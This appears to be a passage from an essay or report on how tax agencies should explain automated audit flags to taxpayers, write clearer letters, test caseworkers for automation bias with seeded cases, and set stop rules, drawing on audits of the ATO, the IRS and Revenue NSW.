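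Tax agencies argue that disclosure helps evaders, and they are right about thresholds. If people know that software flags vehicle claims above $5,000, some will claim $4,990. The Court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result carries the same risk in tax. A taxpayer who learns that a claim $1,200 smaller would not have been flagged can keep next year's claim below that amount. Someone refused a phone contract has less opportunity to misuse such information, because they can't easily invent a higher income.

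The argument is much weaker for facts about one person's return. The taxpayer already knows what they claimed, and needs to know what the agency is comparing it with.

| What the agency can keep confidential | What it can still write to the taxpayer |
|---|---|
| The vehicle claim that triggers a flag | "You claimed $6,200 for your car. Which trips were for work?" |
| The weight the model gives to a wage mismatch | "You declared $41,000 in wages, but your employer reported $48,000." |
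| The score and the threshold | "A computer model helped us choose your return. A caseworker will make the decision." |

A tax preparer with a thousand clients could still compare their letters and work out some of the rules. Choosing some returns at random makes this less useful, because a return below a suspected threshold could still be chosen. In the few cases where even telling the taxpayer the fact would expose an informant or a criminal investigation, the agency could show it to the tribunal in confidence.

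Secrecy can also hide unlawful rules. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a parent who received a letter about missing invoices could not have learned from it that the model used nationality. An agency should therefore disclose what kinds of data it uses and let an outside regulator inspect the rest.

### Reasons and appeals in Revenue NSW's letters

A taxpayer who has answered needs to know what the agency concluded from the answer. The Audit Office of NSW examined 39 letters in which Revenue NSW gave its decisions to people who had asked for help because they couldn't pay their fines. The letters were about fines, but a tax agency writes similar ones to people who owe tax.

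| What the letter contained | Share of letters to which it applied |
|---|---|
| A clear outcome | 100% |
| Clear reasons for the decision | 64% |
| Details of other support services | 54% |
| Some acknowledgement of the person's hardship | 34% |
| Appeal details, when refusing or cancelling a work and development order | 21% |
| How to complain | 0% |

A work and development order lets someone in hardship clear a fine through unpaid work, a course or treatment. The 21 percent covers only letters that refused or cancelled an order, so it may come from just a few letters. Every letter refusing to write off a fine explained how to appeal, which suggests that the fault was in a template and would be easy to fix. The auditors did not review phone calls, and staff may have given some of the missing information that way.

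People who aren't given the appeal details can miss out on a better outcome. In 2024–25 the board that hears these appeals changed 20 of the 26 decisions it considered on fines and state debts, most often by adjusting or adding a payment plan.

Revenue NSW wrote to an applicant it had recorded as culturally and linguistically diverse, refusing to halve a fine. The letter described two legal conditions and cited a section of the Fines Act, but did not make clear which condition the applicant had failed to meet. It also said that a payment plan was appropriate if the person could manage the debt over 12 months. If that was the reason for the refusal, Revenue NSW could have written, "We think you can afford $40 a fortnight, because you told us you have $90 left after rent and food." The applicant could then have replied that the rent had gone up. Revenue NSW told the auditors that it explains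 its view of what people can afford only in general terms.

### A poor letter rewritten

An invented agency sends this letter to the father whose daughter moved in with him last spring:

> NOTICE OF REVIEW: REF 4471-C
>
> Under section 14(2), we have selected your claim for a dependant credit for review because of inconsistencies in the information we hold. You must send all evidence that you are entitled to the credit within 14 days. If you do not, we will disallow the claim and you may face penalties. We have withheld your refund. Do not reply to this message.

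He can't tell what the inconsistency is, what would resolve it or whom to ask. A better letter would be:

> Dear Mr Hale,
>
> We need to check one part of your tax return before we pay all of your refund. We have not decided that anything is wrong.
>
> You claimed $1,800 for your daughter Ella. The child support registry lists her at a different address from yours. That entry is two years old, so it may be out of date.
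>
> Did Ella live with you for more than half of last year? If she did, please tell me when she moved in and send one document that shows she lived at your address. A letter from her school or doctor is enough.
>
> Please reply by 12 June. You can send a photo through our website, use the enclosed envelope or phone me. If you need more time, I can give you another four weeks.
>
> We will pay $1,100 of your refund this week. We will not decide about the other $1,800 until I have read your reply. If I don't hear from you, I will try to phone you before we decide.
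>
> If we refuse the claim, we will write to explain why. You will then have 60 days to appeal, free of charge.
>
> Maria Costa, caseworker
> 555 0142, weekdays 9 to 5. We can arrange a free interpreter.

The new letter is longer, but the father has only one question to answer and one document to find. The agency holds back only the money in doubt, so he can use the rest while he waits. The caseworker mentions a different address without giving it, because Ella's mother may have good reason to keep it from him.

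Before using a letter like this, the agency should show it to a dozen people who know little about tax and ask what they would do next. HMRC sent out its 14-page version without testing it on anyone or consulting its own customer experience specialists.

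## Measuring whether the process works

HMRC learned from thousands of phone calls that its child benefit checks were going wrong. An agency that measures its own decisions can find such problems sooner, including ones nobody phones about. Most agencies already collect some figures, but the easiest ones to collect can look the same whether or not the process works.

### Why the usual figures mislead

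An override rate of 5 percent can result from an accurate model or from caseworkers who approve almost every flag. An office that overrides 50 of 1,000 flags may have caught every false one. But if 500 were false, it has acted against at least 450 people who had done nothing wrong.

Revenue per case is also flawed, because it counts money collected from people who owed nothing. Suppose one team closes 100 cases and brings in $90,000, or $900 a case, but $30,000 of that came from 30 people who owed nothing and never answered the letters. Another team closes 100 cases and brings in $70,000, or $700 a case, all of it owed. Without the money it should not have taken, the first team's figure is $600 a case, and that still leaves out the harm to the 30 people.

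The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) reports a "strike rate", the share of closed cases in which staff adjusted at least one claim. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), a report by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), gives strike rates of 97.86 and 99.60 percent in July 2024 for two models that select work-expense claims. These rates are high, but the measure counts a $10 adjustment the same as a $10,000 one. The rate would also be close to 100 percent if staff agreed with the model every time.

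The ATO told ANAO that it had set baselines before introducing the models in August 2021, but it did not compare the strike rates with those baselines in its regular reports. If staff had adjusted 97 percent of the cases they picked themselves, the models would have added very little.

### Testing caseworkers with seeded cases

The most direct way to test whether caseworkers catch the software's mistakes is to give them cases where the software is known to be wrong. Suppose an agency prepares 200 files in which the taxpayer did nothing wrong but the software recommends a penalty, and mixes them into the ordinary queue. If caseworkers uphold 60 of those recommendations, they have missed 30 percent of the mistakes, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

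Caseworkers might have got some of those 60 files wrong even without the recommendation. The agency therefore also needs 200 matched files without one. The simplest way to match them is to use the same files and randomly choose which caseworker gets which version. If caseworkers wrongly penalise the taxpayer in 20 of the files without a recommendation, or 10 percent, the wrong recommendation accounts for the other 20 percentage points. This gap is an estimate of automation bias, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

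The test also needs files in which the recommendation is right, because a caseworker who overrode every recommendation would get a perfect result on the wrong ones. Suppose that caseworkers wrongly close 15 percent of these files when they see the recommendation and 25 percent when they don't. Showing the recommendation then prevents 10 errors per 100 files when it is right and causes 20 when it is wrong. If both kinds of error matter equally, showing recommendations reduces errors overall only if fewer than a third are wrong.

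Many useful models would fail that test. If half the flags are false, caseworkers in this example make 22.5 errors per 100 cases with the recommendation and 17.5 without it. The agency could keep using the model to choose which returns to check, but should hide the recommendation from the people who check them.

A test file without a recommendation will stand out if every other file in the queue has one. The agency can avoid this by withholding the recommendation from some real cases too. It should tell caseworkers that it runs tests, without saying which files are tests, and count the test files towards their quotas.

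The results are better for judging the process than individual caseworkers. If ten caseworkers share the 200 files, each sees only 20. A caseworker who upholds wrong recommendations in 6 of them has a rate of 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so a published ranking of the ten would mostly reflect luck.

### Keeping test cases away from real taxpayers

A caseworker who doesn't know that a file is a test will try to act on it. The agency should therefore block the action after the caseworker decides and before anything leaves the building:

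1. Invent the taxpayers, or take closed cases and change every name, address, account and reference number so that none belongs to a real person.
2. Put a marker on each test file that caseworkers can't see. Set every system that sends letters, changes accounts or orders payments to reject a file with the marker.
3. Before the test starts, send ten dummy files all the way through, including a garnishee order, and confirm that the systems reject them.
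4. Give each invented taxpayer a phone number and email address that the test team answers, so that a caseworker who makes contact doesn't reach a stranger.
5. Compare the number of actions caseworkers approved on test files with the number the systems blocked each day. If the two differ, stop the test and find the missing file.
6. Remove the test files from the agency's statistics and from the data it uses to train models.

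The agency should not attach a deliberately wrong recommendation to a real taxpayer's open case, even if someone plans to correct it later, because that person could be on leave when a garnishee order goes out.

### The full set of measures

Seeded cases test only the review. An agency also needs to know which taxpayers the model misses, whether its own actions change anything, and what happens to people afterwards.

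| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations upheld in seeded cases | Whether caseworkers catch mistakes | The test files may be easier than real ones |
| Errors found in random audits | Wrong returns that the model didn't flag | Auditors also miss things |
| Payment in a held-back group | What people would have done without the action | The group may be too small |
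| False flags by income and ethnic group | Who bears the model's mistakes | The agency may count silence as guilt |
| Overrides by caseworker and direction | Who softens actions and who hardens them | Some caseworkers get harder cases |
| Time per case | Reviews too short to be real | An open file is not always a file someone is reading |
| Decisions reversed on appeal | Mistakes that survived the review | Few people appeal |
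| Hardship found only after the action | What the earlier inquiry missed | Many people never report it |

Random audits should include returns that the model did not flag. In the earlier example of 100,000 returns, the model flagged 6,000 and missed 2,000 wrong ones among the other 94,000. If the agency audited 400 of those 94,000 at random, it would expect to find eight or nine wrong returns and could roughly estimate how many the model missed.

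An agency can turn its everyday work into a randomised trial by choosing some people at random as a held-back group and leaving them alone for a while. Suppose it phones 4,000 debtors and half pay within two months, while 40 percent of a held-back group of 1,000 pay in the same period without a call. About 1,600 of the 4,000 would have paid anyway, so the calls caused only about 400 of the 2,000 payments. The agency should not hold back protections, such as a pause for illness, and it may need to exclude cases where money is about to disappear.

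An agency needs to measure both the share of flags that are false and the share of correct returns that are flagged. For example, two groups might each file 10,000 correct returns. The model flags 1,000 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and half the flags in each group are false. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who files a correct return has a 5 percent chance of being flagged in the first group and a 1 percent chance in the second. An agency that checked only the reliability of its flags would miss this difference.

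The ATO checked its work-expense models for bias towards flagging men and bias towards flagging people who prepared their own returns, and cleared them of both, according to iTnews' *ATO's AI models draw deep scrutiny*. These checks were sensible, but they did not cover income or ethnicity. Few tax agencies record ethnicity, but an agency can estimate it from names and neighbourhoods, as researchers did for IRS audits. It should hide the estimates from caseworkers.

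Overrides should be counted by direction, because two caseworkers with the same total can have opposite habits. Each may override 10 cases in 100, one always to make the action milder and the other always to make it harsher. Their records are comparable only if cases are assigned at random. The share of severe actions approved in under a minute is more useful than the average review time, since one 40-minute review can raise the average even when many others took ten seconds.

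To measure hardship, the agency could phone 200 randomly chosen people a month after taking money from them. It should ask what they went without as a result and report their answers alongside the revenue collected.

### When to stop the system

An agency should decide in advance which results would make it stop, because managers who are counting on the revenue will find reasons to continue. It can start by weighing benefit against harm, as when setting the cut-off for a vulnerability model. If a justified action gains $800 on average and a wrong one does $4,000 of harm, the actions do more good than harm only if fewer than one in six are wrong.

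The agency should stop well before that point, since its estimate of harm is uncertain and a pause usually causes only some delay. One workable rule is to have someone outside the collection team reread 200 randomly chosen completed actions each quarter, and to stop if more than 20 were wrong. This rule has less than a 1 in 500 chance of stopping the system by bad luck if the true error rate is 5 percent, and about a 97 percent chance of stopping it if the true rate is 15 percent.

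Other signs call for other limits. The figures here are suggestions, and each agency should set its own.

| What the agency finds | What it should stop |
|---|---|
| More than 20 of 200 completed actions were wrong | That type of adverse action |
| Automation bias of more than 10 points, even after subtracting the margin of error | Showing the recommendation to caseworkers |
| Honest people in one group are more than twice as likely to be flagged, by more than chance can explain | Severe actions based on that score |
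| Weekly calls about an exercise reach three times the expected number | Opening new cases |
| An order against someone who has died or already paid | The whole batch, on the same day |

The hypothetical seeded test would trigger the second limit, because its 20-point gap is still 12 points after subtracting the 8-point margin. HMRC might have stopped its child benefit exercise weeks earlier under the fourth limit, given how fast calls increased.

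Someone who is not evaluated on revenue should have the power to stop the system. Reminders and refunds can continue in the meantime. Before restarting, the agency should fix the cause of the fault, repeat the test and reopen the affected decisions.

### What auditors found at the Australian Taxation Office

Few tax agencies seem to measure whether the process works. The Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models of its own in production in May 2024. That August, 74 percent of them, or about 32, had no completed ethics assessment, although the agency's rules required one.

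The ANAO examined the 14 models that the ATO had put into use since July 2023. It found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring or fairness checks after launch for any of them. The ATO had set technical measures of performance for only one. The ATO also gave the auditors no evidence that it tracked whether the models saved staff time, reduced risk or raised revenue.

The ATO had a partial excuse, because all 14 models had been in use for less than a year and ten looked for patterns in data without being given the right answers. The ATO said that technical measures for these ten were hard to develop. That is true of measures of accuracy, but an official can still check how many of 100 cases picked out by such a model deserved attention. The audit examined governance rather than the models' results, so the models may have worked well, but the ATO could not have shown it.

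One tool did get a proper evaluation. It reads the receipts that taxpayers send in and suggests which ones support which claims. A draft evaluation of its use in the 2022 tax season found that it did not significantly reduce processing times overall, and by July 2024 the ATO had not completed another evaluation of processing times. In *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit* (Watson, 2026), the ATO's chief data officer nonetheless described the tool as saving auditors time, but gave no figures. It may do so by now, since the software has had years to improve.

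The ATO accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations and planned to have a full register of its models and a system for monitoring them by December 2026. Its progress is hard to judge from outside. In its public statement on AI, updated in February 2026, the ATO says it closely monitors whether its tools bring the intended benefits or cause unintended harm. The statement doesn't mention the register or the deadline, and Watson's speech in April did not report on them either. A May 2026 version of the statement still listed a separate AI policy, due in December 2025, as coming "soon". In its plans for 2026–27, ANAO's *Australian Taxation Office* still lists the governance of IT and data among the agency's main risks.

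The same statement promises that a human will make every decision that adversely affects taxpayers' rights. The ATO has not published review times or results from seeded cases, which would show how well it keeps that promise.

Auditors can also recommend a measure that causes problems when used alone. In June 2026 the national audit office recommended that the ATO set a specific target for reducing small businesses' collectable debt, which had grown by nearly 118 percent in eight years (Tse, 2026, *ATO audit recommends SME debt collection targets*). A target is reasonable after that much growth. But staff could meet it by helping businesses pay, writing debts off or enforcing against owners who are ill, so the ATO should report hardship alongside it.

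### What inspectors found at the IRS

The IRS's AI governance policy already requires the agency to measure, monitor and evaluate the continuing performance of its "high-impact" AI, and to arrange independent reviews.

In a May 2025 report, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS was not using audit results to refine the models that help select returns. TIGTA recommended that the IRS regularly use those results to monitor and improve the models, and combine several models where appropriate. It also recommended measuring whether the models achieved the expected benefits or became less accurate over time.

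Feeding audit results back into the algorithm would help more if the results included random audits and did not count taxpayers who never replied as having filed wrong returns.

The September 2026 news that the IRS had not assessed the risks of some of its AI also came from TIGTA. Cohn's article is based on *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which TIGTA issued on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service. The report's findings on testing are more modest than the headlines suggest. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that IRS staff told the inspectors they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI. Only one of the five uses the inspectors examined had documents describing the tests.

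Nobody can repeat an undocumented test after the data changes, or check whether it covered people who claim refundable credits. Still, missing documents don't prove that nobody ran the tests, and five cases are too few to support a percentage for the whole agency. IRS managers admitted that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, and that they had not made record-keeping a priority. The agency said it had since introduced standard procedures for checking data, and promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments of the high-impact AI it was already using.

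Two other findings suggest that the problem is wider. GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's list of AI uses did not explain how the tool would benefit the agency, which makes it difficult to choose a measure of success. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that TIGTA also found the IRS's data on chatbot performance unreliable. An agency therefore also has to check that its measurements are reliable.

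### The hardship target that nobody monitored

Revenue NSW set a target for the quality of its decisions, which was that the Hardship Review Board would overturn fewer than 10 percent of applications. The Board hears appeals from people refused help with fines and debts. The Audit Office of NSW found that Revenue NSW had the data but did not monitor the target or report on it.

The target is also ambiguous, because the agency could miss it badly or meet it easily depending on what it divides by. The board changed 20 of the 26 decisions it considered in 2024–25, or 77 percent. If Revenue NSW had refused 1,000 applications that year, those 20 changes would be 2 percent of refusals. Neither figure is the true error rate, because people who appeal are not typical of those who don't.

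One of the board's three members represents the department that Revenue NSW belongs to, so a good score would be weaker evidence than the board's website implies when it describes the board as independent of Revenue NSW. Revenue NSW also had no formal way of learning from the board's decisions, so it could repeat the same mistake with everyone who didn't appeal.

Revenue NSW's other staff targets mostly concerned volume and speed, such as how long staff took to answer and handle calls. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes finding out that a caller is homeless does badly on that measure. The agency told the auditors that good performance in hardship assistance is hard to define because outcomes can't always be quantified. But the agency could measure some outcomes by rereading a random sample of refusals and asking people three months later whether they had kept up their payment plans. The auditors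 recommended that the department evaluate the hardship policy and publish the results by October 2026.

### What a small agency can afford

These checks take time that caseworkers could spend on cases. The seeded test needs 400 files, half with correct recommendations and half with wrong ones, each in two versions. At 15 minutes to prepare a file and four minutes to read each version, that takes about 153 hours. Rereading 200 completed actions at 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, and making 200 phone calls at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. One round of all three takes about 270 hours, which costs $16,200 at $60 an hour.

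If caseworkers each work 1,600 hours a year, an annual round takes less than 1 percent of their time in an agency of 20 caseworkers and nearly 6 percent in an agency of three.

The benefit depends on how many people the agency flags. If it wrongly flags 2,000 people a year and caseworkers uphold 30 percent of those flags, it pursues 600 people wrongly. If the test leads to changes that halve this number, the agency spares 300 people at a cost of $54 each, which is less than most penalties. But if it wrongly flags only 40 people a year, the same improvement spares six people at a cost of $2,700 each. Such an agency would do better to have a second caseworker read every severe case.

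A test with 50 wrong recommendations instead of 200 can still reveal a big problem, since a result of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points. If caseworkers catch all 50, the true failure rate is probably below 6 percent. Small agencies could also share test files, after adapting them to local law.

Random audits are much harder to afford. An audit by post costs the IRS $564 on average, so 400 would cost about $226,000, and most would trouble people who had done nothing wrong. A small agency could do 80 a year and combine five years of results, though a change in tax law would make the older results less useful. It could also avoid much of the expense by using simple data matching, which is easier to check than a model's prediction.

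An agency that can't manage even the 50-file test and a few dozen phone calls can't know whether its reviewers protect anyone. It can still use scores to decide who gets a reminder, but it should not use them to decide whose bank account to seize money from.
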